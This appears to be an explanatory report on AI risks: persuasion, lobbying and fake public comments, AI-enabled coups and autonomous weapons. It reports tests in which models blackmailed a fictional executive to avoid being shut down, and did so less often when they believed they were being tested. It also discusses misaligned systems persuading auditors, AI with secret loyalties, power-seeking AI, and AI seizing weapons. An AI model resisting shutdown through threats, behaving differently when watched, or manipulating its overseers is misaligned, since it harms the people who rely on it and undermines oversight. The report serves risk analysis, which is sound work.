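A developer's own staff could be targets too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. It might only need to convince a tired reviewer that a worrying test result was a mistake.

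### Blackmail in tests

Blackmail is another way to influence one important person, and it doesn't require winning an argument. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, in which each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

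Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before attempting it.

Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, and at the time it knew of no similar behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This difference makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting. But these models are now more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

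The tests measure a model's propensity to make threats, but they don't show whether a real executive would give in or call the company's security team. A model with access to a company's email may have damaging information about many people, so the simplest protection is to limit what it can read.

### Long relationships with chatbots

People have come to serious harm during long relationships with chatbots. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the app Replika, which encouraged him when he described his plan. Chail was psychotic at the time. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years in custody.

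In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots and become deeply attached to it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. People in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbots.

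OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was more than a million people.

Attachment can also lead people to act on a model's behalf. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some compared losing the old model to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Users' attachment helped reverse the decision to retire GPT-4o, though there is no evidence that the model was trying to save itself.

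These cases show that some people will take a chatbot's encouragement very seriously, though none shows an AI recruiting someone for a plan of its own. Chail already had his plan, and the chatbot encouraged it. An average over thousands of short conversations can hide such strong reactions. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and mental health among the subjects that future manipulation tests might need to cover.

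### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

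The threshold does not quantify "substantially". In the Google DeepMind study, the model nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides on an investment, but the investments were hypothetical and participants had about a dollar at stake. Google has not published a rule for converting a result like that into expected deaths or financial losses.

OpenAI prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand, and the best argument for this is that the harm depends on how people use the model. A single persuasive message about immigration may be harmless, but the same message from 10,000 fake accounts is an influence operation, and evaluators can't distinguish the two by testing the model alone. Secret persuasion also had a weak effect in everyday use, which shows that tests with paid volunteers can be a poor guide to what happens after release.

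The best argument for testing first is that monitoring may come too late or miss the harm. A company can't monitor a model that people have downloaded, and it may not see where a customer posts the text its model writes. A person whom a chatbot has manipulated may be the least likely to complain. Testing can at least show whether a new model is much more manipulative than the previous one while the developer can still change it.

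The two companies also focus on different dangers. Google's threshold concerns what a model does to the person talking to it, which researchers can study in an experiment. OpenAI's examples are mostly organised campaigns, where the pattern of accounts and messages matters more. A developer needs to test for the first danger and monitor for the second, and Google's framework already provides for both.

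## Lobbying and political influence

Lobbying is an attempt to influence government decisions, usually by contacting the people who make them. Persuading one official often isn't enough, because that official may still need a majority, a budget or the legal authority to act.

Suppose a bank wants to weaken a proposed rule on how much money it must hold in reserve. It could hire a former regulator who can get a meeting with the current one, or donate to politicians' campaigns. It could give the agency calculations that the agency has no staff to do, get thousands of customers to write in, or draft a paragraph for the agency to put in the rule. AI can help most with the calculations, the letters and the drafting, and less with getting the meeting.

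Drafting matters because officials sometimes copy text from outsiders. US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from the public and consider them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used AI models to match them to the rules. Where agencies changed a provision, they took wording directly from about 11% of the comments matched to it and paraphrased another 12%. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. An ordinary comment is much less likely to be used, since these figures exclude comments on provisions that agencies did not change.

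### Who is lobbying

"AI lobbying" can mean that human lobbyists use AI as a tool, that an AI system seeks political influence for itself, or that AI companies lobby about AI law. Only the first two depend on what AI systems can do, because AI companies can lobby with staff and money, as oil companies do. There is still good reason to watch the companies. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reported a dramatic increase in lobbying around language models and warned that corporate power could get in the way of effective regulation.

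Almost all the public evidence on AI and political influence is about people using AI as a tool. There is no well-documented case of an AI system lobbying a government for its own ends. An AI system doing so would need much the same skills, though, so the evidence about AI as a tool is relevant to that case too.

### Letters to lawmakers

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test of whether an OpenAI model from late 2022 could judge which bills in the US Congress were relevant to particular companies. When the model judged a bill relevant, it also drafted a letter asking the sponsor to change the bill. The model did better than always answering "irrelevant", which was usually the right answer, while the previous OpenAI model did worse. Nay scored the relevance judgments but not the letters, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

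In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University had students write to legislators about six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and used the letters to train GPT-3 to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Legislators answered the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students', according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The gap was almost zero on gun control and health, and about four points on the three issues where the AI did worst.

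Some of the AI's emails contained obvious mistakes, such as one that introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. A current model would be much less likely to make that mistake, so the experiment probably understates how well AI emails would pass as human-written today.

A reply suggests that someone in the office thought the letter came from a real constituent, but it doesn't mean the politician will vote as the letter asks, since offices may answer constituents they have no intention of agreeing with. The larger effect may be that letters count for less. Politicians have treated them as a sign of strong feeling because they take effort to write. If that stops being true, Kreps and Kriner expect politicians to rely more on polls and town meetings. Most of the loss would fall on people whose only way of being heard was to write in, and little on lobbyists who can already get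 a meeting.

### Comments to regulators

Fake public comments predate language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Campaigners for repeal generated more than 8 million of them, and one college student who opposed repeal generated about 7 million with a simple program. Telecom companies had hired firms that submitted comments in the names of fake and dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique, but a language model could make every comment different.

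In the best-known recent case, southern California's regional air quality board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to discourage gas heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item.

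Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of those knew nothing about their letters. One email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers AI tools to its clients. California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

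Nobody knows whether the comments changed the result. The consultant behind the campaign said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was advertising his work. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted *Los Angeles Times* article, quotes agency insiders who thought the emails almost certainly had an influence. It also reports that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant, and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these pressures could have been decisive.

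Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that opposed air quality rules. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several US communities receiving many seemingly fake messages against renewable energy. It is often unclear whether AI wrote the messages. These cases are fraudulent because they use people's names without consent, which doesn't require AI. Asking a chatbot to help write an honest objection is not fraud. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing projects, and those objections can express real opinions.

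### Does volume work?

Marcum and Paine, two former officials who had to read and answer comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that US law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument counts legally.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared more than 12,000 requirements in proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency with the final versions. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. But among requirements within the same rule, the difference could have been due to chance. The agency was about as likely to revise a requirement that commenters opposed as one they supported, and most of its revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on.

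Flooding a federal agency with comments is probably a poor way to change a rule. It may work better on a local board whose members face elections and rarely hear from the public. It can also influence press coverage. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone could inflate the number of comments shown on the US government's website by entering a false figure on a form. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on one proposal when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

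A few well-argued comments could be more effective than thousands of short ones, but AI models have had mixed results writing them. Spangher and colleagues asked several models, the newest of which was GPT-5, how 558 proposed rules should change. Depending on the model, only 18 to 30% of the points it made matched a point a real commenter had made about the same rule. The models' comments sounded like real ones but were vaguer, with less evidence and personal experience. GPT-5-mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its points, compared with 30% of people's points.

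These results don't show that AI would make a bad lobbyist. An agency might need to hear a point that no human raised, and a lobbyist would give the model a client, private data and a goal. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Agencies are also starting to use AI to read the comments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether commenters support a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests using AI to group comments by issue and flag near-duplicates. That would help against mass campaigns. But agencies must be able to explain their decisions in court, which is difficult if nobody knows why the software left out an argument.

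### Influence operations and AI swarms

An influence operation is an organised campaign to shape opinion, often through accounts that hide who runs them. It can affect a government indirectly if officials mistake posts from fake accounts for public opinion.

In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models for work such as writing and translating posts. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold political influence and used Claude to run about 100 fake accounts, including to help decide when they should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral. The companies can report only the operations they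 catch, and these may be clumsier than the ones they miss.

Older campaigns run by people also had less effect than many feared. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and they found no effect on opinions or turnout.

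Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI could remove some limits on such campaigns. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. A swarm could join many separate communities and make an unpopular view look widely shared. It could also harass a judge or journalist until they withdrew from public life. They recommend defending against swarms by looking for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging which posts are true.

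Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and strategy. Their paper is about Africa, where about a third of people use the internet. This limits a swarm's direct audience, but that audience includes many journalists, civil servants and politicians, who may mistake what they see online for national opinion. A swarm could therefore change a policy even if it changed few voters' minds.

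### Loopholes in the law

Someone who can't change a law may be able to get around it. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, extends the idea of hacking from computers to any system of rules. He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. His main example is tax. By one estimate he cites, US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017, using tricks such as moving profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries.

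Schneier expects AI to find such loopholes much faster than lawyers do, and governments to be slow to close them. An oversight in a 2017 US tax law left some bereaved military families with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress took about two years to fix it. A loophole that makes someone rich is harder to close, because the people who benefit will lobby to keep it.

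Schneier (2021) also explains in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* why this hadn't happened yet. An AI would need the rules in a form a computer could use, a clear goal, and feedback on whether its attempts worked. He thought the ambiguity of most human rules would protect them for a while.

That protection is weaker now because language models can read ordinary legal text. Feedback on legal loopholes is still slow, however. A model that finds a software flaw can test it within seconds, but a company may wait years for a court to rule on a tax scheme. A judge can also reject a clever reading that defeats the purpose of the law, a check that software lacks.

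Schneier thinks AI will favour defenders in the long run, since lawmakers could use it to search a bill for loopholes before passing it. This assumes that lawmakers want to find the loopholes, and he notes that lobbyists often put them into bills on purpose.

### From influence to lasting power

A lower tax bill or a weaker rule isn't a catastrophe. The more serious worry is that AI could help a small group take control of a government and keep it. The most detailed account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as political strategy, persuasion and hacking, and identify three dangers:

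- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which would seem to serve an institution while working for that person.
- A few people could have the best AI to themselves.

Some of the report's scenarios depend on military force, but others rely on ordinary politics. In one, which the report calls an executive coup, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a single agency and keeps the best systems for himself. The systems help his party win elections by huge margins and help him spy on the public and take opponents to court. He then uses a staged cyberattack to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

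The plan depends on his opponents having much weaker AI. Several companies currently sell similar models, so an opposition party could use one to plan its own campaign or look for illegal acts by the government. But companies now hold back some abilities for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and those who keep access gain an advantage. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to share strategic abilities widely while restricting the most dangerous ones. That may be hard, because the general improvements that made Mythos Preview good at hacking would probably also make a model better at strategy.

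He also has to win elections, and the experiments on voters give little reason to expect landslides from persuasion alone. This is less of an obstacle for a leader already in power, who could do more damage by weakening the courts or the electoral commission than by winning a few more votes.

The strongest check is that governments consist of people. A president who wants tax officials to investigate his critics needs those officials to obey, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing them with obedient AI would remove this check. It would also let him use powers the law already grants but no government has had enough staff to use fully. Replacing thousands of officials would be slow and visible, which would give courts and legislatures time to object, but they would have to act before he had replaced the people who carry out their orders.

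A ruler who wants to keep power normally needs people to work, pay taxes and fight. Davidson and his co-authors compare AI to oil, which lets some governments fund themselves with little help from their citizens. If AI did most of the work, a general strike would achieve very little. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because no country is close to running without workers.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, judges that a gradual consolidation of power is probably more plausible than a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future where elections continue and voters are happy because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Courts are good at stopping a president who cancels an election, but nobody in this scenario has to do anything so obviously illegal.

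An AI system seeking power for itself can't hold office, so it would need to work through people, perhaps as an adviser they trusted too much. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup could give it the opportunity. Anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power and have few people left to keep it under control.

The argument is convincing as a warning about governments that replace most of their staff with AI systems answering to one person. It is much weaker as a prediction about current models, because nobody has shown that they are better political strategists than experienced politicians. Some precautions would be worthwhile either way, such as the proposal by Davidson and his co-authors that governments buy AI for critical systems from several companies and forbid its use for party politics.

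### Why nobody tests for political strategy

Shevlane and colleagues listed political strategy as a dangerous capability in 2023, but no major framework has a test for it, partly because success is hard to attribute. For example, investigators know how many emails the California air board received and how it voted, but they can't tell whether the emails affected the vote.

Harmful uses of AI in lobbying look like ordinary politics. Davidson and his co-authors note that some steps towards a coup are "continuous with perfectly legal activities (like lobbying)". A request to find senators who might support a bill is almost always innocent, so the danger might show only in a pattern of requests over many months. A model trained to refuse political work would also refuse charities, unions and students.

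Realistic experiments raise ethical problems too. Kreps and Kriner's study took up the time of thousands of legislators with letters from people who didn't exist. A test that tried to change a real law would be much worse.

A useful measure of AI lobbying would need to track decisions, because replies and changes of opinion are poor substitutes. It would need to compare lobbyists who have the model with equally skilled lobbyists who don't, and give their opponents AI as well. It should also record whether the model succeeded through good arguments or deception, because a model that wins honestly is less worrying than one that invents supporters.

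Past rulemakings are a practical place to start. Researchers could give a model a client and a proposed rule that it hadn't seen in training, then have former officials judge its comments and those of professional lobbyists without knowing which were which. That would measure expertise and drafting. To test strategy, researchers could run a simulated legislature for several weeks, with experienced politicians playing the members and two teams trying to pass opposing bills. The cost would limit the test to a few teams and the results would be rough, but they would reflect the ability that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind more closely than a score in a forecasting competition.

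## Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It doesn't need AI. A landmine, for example, explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding at that moment whether that person should die. AI lets engineers build autonomous weapons that can travel long distances and search for and recognise particular kinds of target.

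### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US policy. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone activates it, the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model.

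The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. Its 2021 position describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how the definition applies to several existing weapons.

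| Weapon | Autonomous under the US directive? | Autonomous for the ICRC? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The directive doesn't apply to mines | Yes |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes, even if an operator supervises it | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No |
| Drone that loses its radio link and hits the tank its pilot chose | No, semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that loses its radio link and looks for any tank | Yes | Yes |

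The last two rows could describe the same drone with different software settings. This makes claims about autonomous attacks hard to check, because wreckage may contain a computer that can recognise tanks without showing how the operator had set it.

The US definition also depends on what a weapon's makers intended. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, the link fails, and the drone hits a tractor instead. Nobody chose the tractor, but the drone is still semi-autonomous because its makers intended it to attack only what the pilot selected. Gubrud (2015) complained that the original version of the directive gave semi-autonomous weapons "a green light", including those meant to kill people, because it didn't require the extra approval for them that autonomous weapons needed.

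### AI that advises commanders

Armies also use AI to suggest targets to people. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons leaves out these decision-support systems, because a person makes the final choice.

A person who approves targets chosen by AI may give them little thought. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts checked every target independently.

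An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name that a targeting system recommends can approve 180 an hour. Such quick approval does little to protect civilians, so an advisory system can be more dangerous than a fully autonomous one that shoots down missiles over the sea.

### How far armies have used them

Simple autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces generally use them against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. Mines are the main exception. Evidence of use is much weaker for weapons that seek out people or vehicles.

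The most famous case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government had hunted down retreating fighters a year earlier, using weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that the drone was in autonomous mode during any particular attack, or that it killed anyone, but many news reports concluded that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone couldn't attack unless an operator pressed a button.

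In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks on Russian targets without human involvement. The company is the only source for this claim.

A more limited kind of autonomy is common in Ukraine. A pilot marks a target, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight so that it can keep going if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this automation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC would call these drones autonomous weapons.

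Ukraine's security service said that pilots remotely controlled the drones that attacked Russian airbases on June 1, 2025. When some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route and detonated at targets chosen in advance. Later that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks. The drones coordinated which would strike and when, but a person chose the target.

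Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. That would make it an autonomous weapon under both definitions, but the evidence came from Russia's enemy and was mostly about what the drone's computer could do.

In February 2026 the United States used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, in combat for the first time, against Iran. The US military had described the drone as designed to operate autonomously, but did not say that it chose its own targets. A drone that flies itself to coordinates a person picked isn't an autonomous weapon.

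There is no public proof in any of these cases that a drone chose and killed a person by itself. Manufacturers and the armies facing their weapons both have reasons to exaggerate what the weapons can do. Armies that use such weapons may have reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of proof doesn't show that no drone has done so.

### Why armies want them

Radio jamming is the most pressing reason for militaries to adopt autonomous weapons. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US directive on such weapons argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine has shown AI weapons to be necessary, because jamming can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Autonomous weapons also require fewer pilots within range of enemy fire, and they let a country that is short of soldiers use more drones than it has pilots.

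Some defences hardly work without autonomy. A ship facing a dozen missiles at once may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a sailor to approve every shot. A base attacked by hundreds of autonomous drones would have the same problem. A country that gave up autonomous defences while its rivals kept autonomous weapons would be in serious danger.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can wait to be sure of a target because no soldier dies if the enemy shoots first. Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Human control has also failed to protect civilians in Ukraine, where a UN commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone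 pilots had deliberately hunted civilians in the Kherson region, although their cameras showed them whom they were attacking.

Arkin's argument is still a prediction. Software can already tell a tank from a bus in good conditions, but the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and recognising them requires understanding what people are doing. An obedient robot would also carry out a commander's order to kill civilians, whereas the pilots in Kherson could have refused.

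### Cheap mass killing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. A cheap drone can find and kill a person without a pilot.
2. A few people could therefore launch as many drones as they could get.
3. They could get an enormous number.
4. Defences would fail to stop most of them.

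Autonomy matters most to the second premise. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, and the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part. The organisers had to recruit, threaten or persuade all of them. Someone with enough autonomous drones would need only a small staff. Russell also points out that drones could pick out victims by age or sex and, unlike a nuclear bomb, would leave the city standing for the attacker to use.

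Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the original Pentagon directive, disagreed with Russell in a 2017 article. He pointed out that armies were already developing ways to shoot down and jam small drones, that people can shelter behind walls and nets, and that terrorists would struggle to get thousands of military-grade weapons.

The defences would have to be very good. If they stopped 95% of a million drones, 50,000 would still get through. If each of those killed one person, the disaster would be "extreme" by Shevlane and colleagues' definition. Jamming also works less well on drones that don't need a radio link.

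Scharre's point about supply is stronger. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, so a country can produce them in huge numbers, but Ukraine did it with a national industry during a war. Any group that could build a million autonomous drones would almost certainly be a government, and many governments can already destroy a city with bombs and artillery. Drones would make the killing cheaper and more selective, which could make a government more willing to attack.

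A terrorist group is more likely to get a few hundred weapons. These could kill more than 50 people, which would meet the threshold in California's law, but they would fall far short of mass destruction.

### Wars that start by accident

Scharre worries more about speed. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes a possible "flash war", named after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. In that crash, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Automated trading made the fall much worse. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices move too fast, but no equivalent body can pause fighting between two hostile armies.

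A flash war can happen only if rival governments place autonomous weapons close together and the weapons react to each other in a way nobody planned. The exchange then has to escalate faster than officers can understand it, and the governments have to treat the result as a deliberate attack and respond with more force.

Automated weapons have made deadly mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after misidentifying them as enemy missiles, killing three people. The US Army had tested the Patriot for years, and neither jet was trying to confuse it. Rival armies, however, can't test their secret systems against each other before a crisis. In a RAND Corporation war game published in 2020, human experts played the United States, China and other countries, and the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players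 had not intended.

The last step of the argument, from an accidental clash to war, is the easiest to doubt. A clash may be over in seconds, but leaders can still take hours or days to decide whether to go to war over it. Losing a machine also creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. When Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

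That restraint is less likely if the machines have killed many people, or if a government fears it will lose its own weapons unless it uses them immediately. An accidental clash between autonomous forces would be most dangerous in a crisis where both sides already expected an attack.

### Language models in war games

A military's leaders might also escalate a conflict too quickly if they relied on AI for advice. Researchers have tested this by having language models play national leaders.

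In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations where eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country. The models chose actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attacks. All five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their armies, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model safer and more helpful escalated most severely.

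Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and published the results in February 2026. Each model led a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or met its opponent's demands, even when losing badly.

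Those results need a comparison with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models made broadly similar choices to the experts, though they could be more aggressive. They were also bad at imitating different kinds of people. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did.

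War games are weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack in a real crisis. Human players can also be reckless in games, because nobody dies, and a model may detect that it is in a game. Its training data contains many stories in which a crisis ends in war, and the game's designers influence the result by deciding which actions are available and what counts as winning. The games are better evidence that nobody should let a model decide whether to launch a nuclear attack, since its behaviour changes with details that have little to do with the danger.

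Governments seem to agree that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in November 2024. Their statement doesn't cover advice from AI systems, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept what a system recommended.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

A ruler who loses public support can hold power by force only if armed people obey. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If autonomous weapons could do soldiers' work, a few people who controlled them could stay in power against almost everyone's wishes. Soldiers' refusal to obey would then no longer be an obstacle to the kind of political takeover that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

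Soldiers' refusal to obey often fails to stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Dictators usually find enough people willing to shoot, so autonomous weapons would matter mainly where refusal would otherwise have spread.

Those cases could be among the most important, because mass refusal is one of the few ways a population can remove a government that controls the courts and elections. A ruler with an autonomous army could stay in power even if every human soldier refused to serve.

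No government is close to having an army of autonomous weapons that could replace its soldiers. Drones can kill people in a street, but they can't search houses, guard prisoners or run a checkpoint for months. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that it had captured a Russian position and its soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but people controlled the machines remotely. Autonomous weapons would also need mechanics, ammunition and software updates, so a ruler would still depend on some people. But there would be far fewer of them, and a thousand technicians are easier to bribe or frighten than half a million soldiers.

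A legislature could require weapons to reject orders to attack the country's own citizens, and could divide the authority to activate the weapons among several institutions. These safeguards would work only if the ruler couldn't replace the software. Lawmakers would also have to act before the weapons were in use, because afterwards the ruler would have little reason to listen to them.

### Losing control of the weapons

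Hackers or a misaligned AI system could also turn weapons against the people who own them. The attacker would have to reach the weapons through software, make them carry out its commands, and do enough damage to cause a catastrophe before anyone regained control.

There is good evidence for the first step. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that, between 2012 and 2017, testers found serious security flaws in nearly all the major weapon systems that the Pentagon tested during development. Some testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, though defenders can use them to find the same flaws. The ICRC also lists hacking and "spoofing" (sending false signals) among the ways an autonomous weapon could end up hitting civilians.

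There is no public evidence of a misaligned AI system seizing real weapons. In 2023 news organisations reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept stopping it from attacking. The colonel who told the story later said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment nobody had run.

Most weapons also run out of energy or ammunition quickly. A stolen fleet of small drones might fly for half an hour before it needed people to recharge and rearm it. An attacker who wanted lasting power would have to control the bases and supplies as well. A brief attack could still kill thousands of people if the fleet was large and near a city, or start a war if the victims blamed another country.

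Removing the radio link would make a weapon harder to hack in flight, but it would prevent its owners from calling it back. Putting the same software on every drone makes the fleet cheaper to maintain, but one flaw might let an attacker take over the whole fleet. An army could limit the damage by using different software in different units and requiring a physical action, such as turning a key, to arm each weapon. Both precautions would reduce the speed and savings that make autonomous weapons attractive.

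### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically bans or restricts autonomous weapons as a group. The general laws of war still apply, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a third. The resolutions called for studies and further discussion, but the General Assembly can't impose rules on governments.

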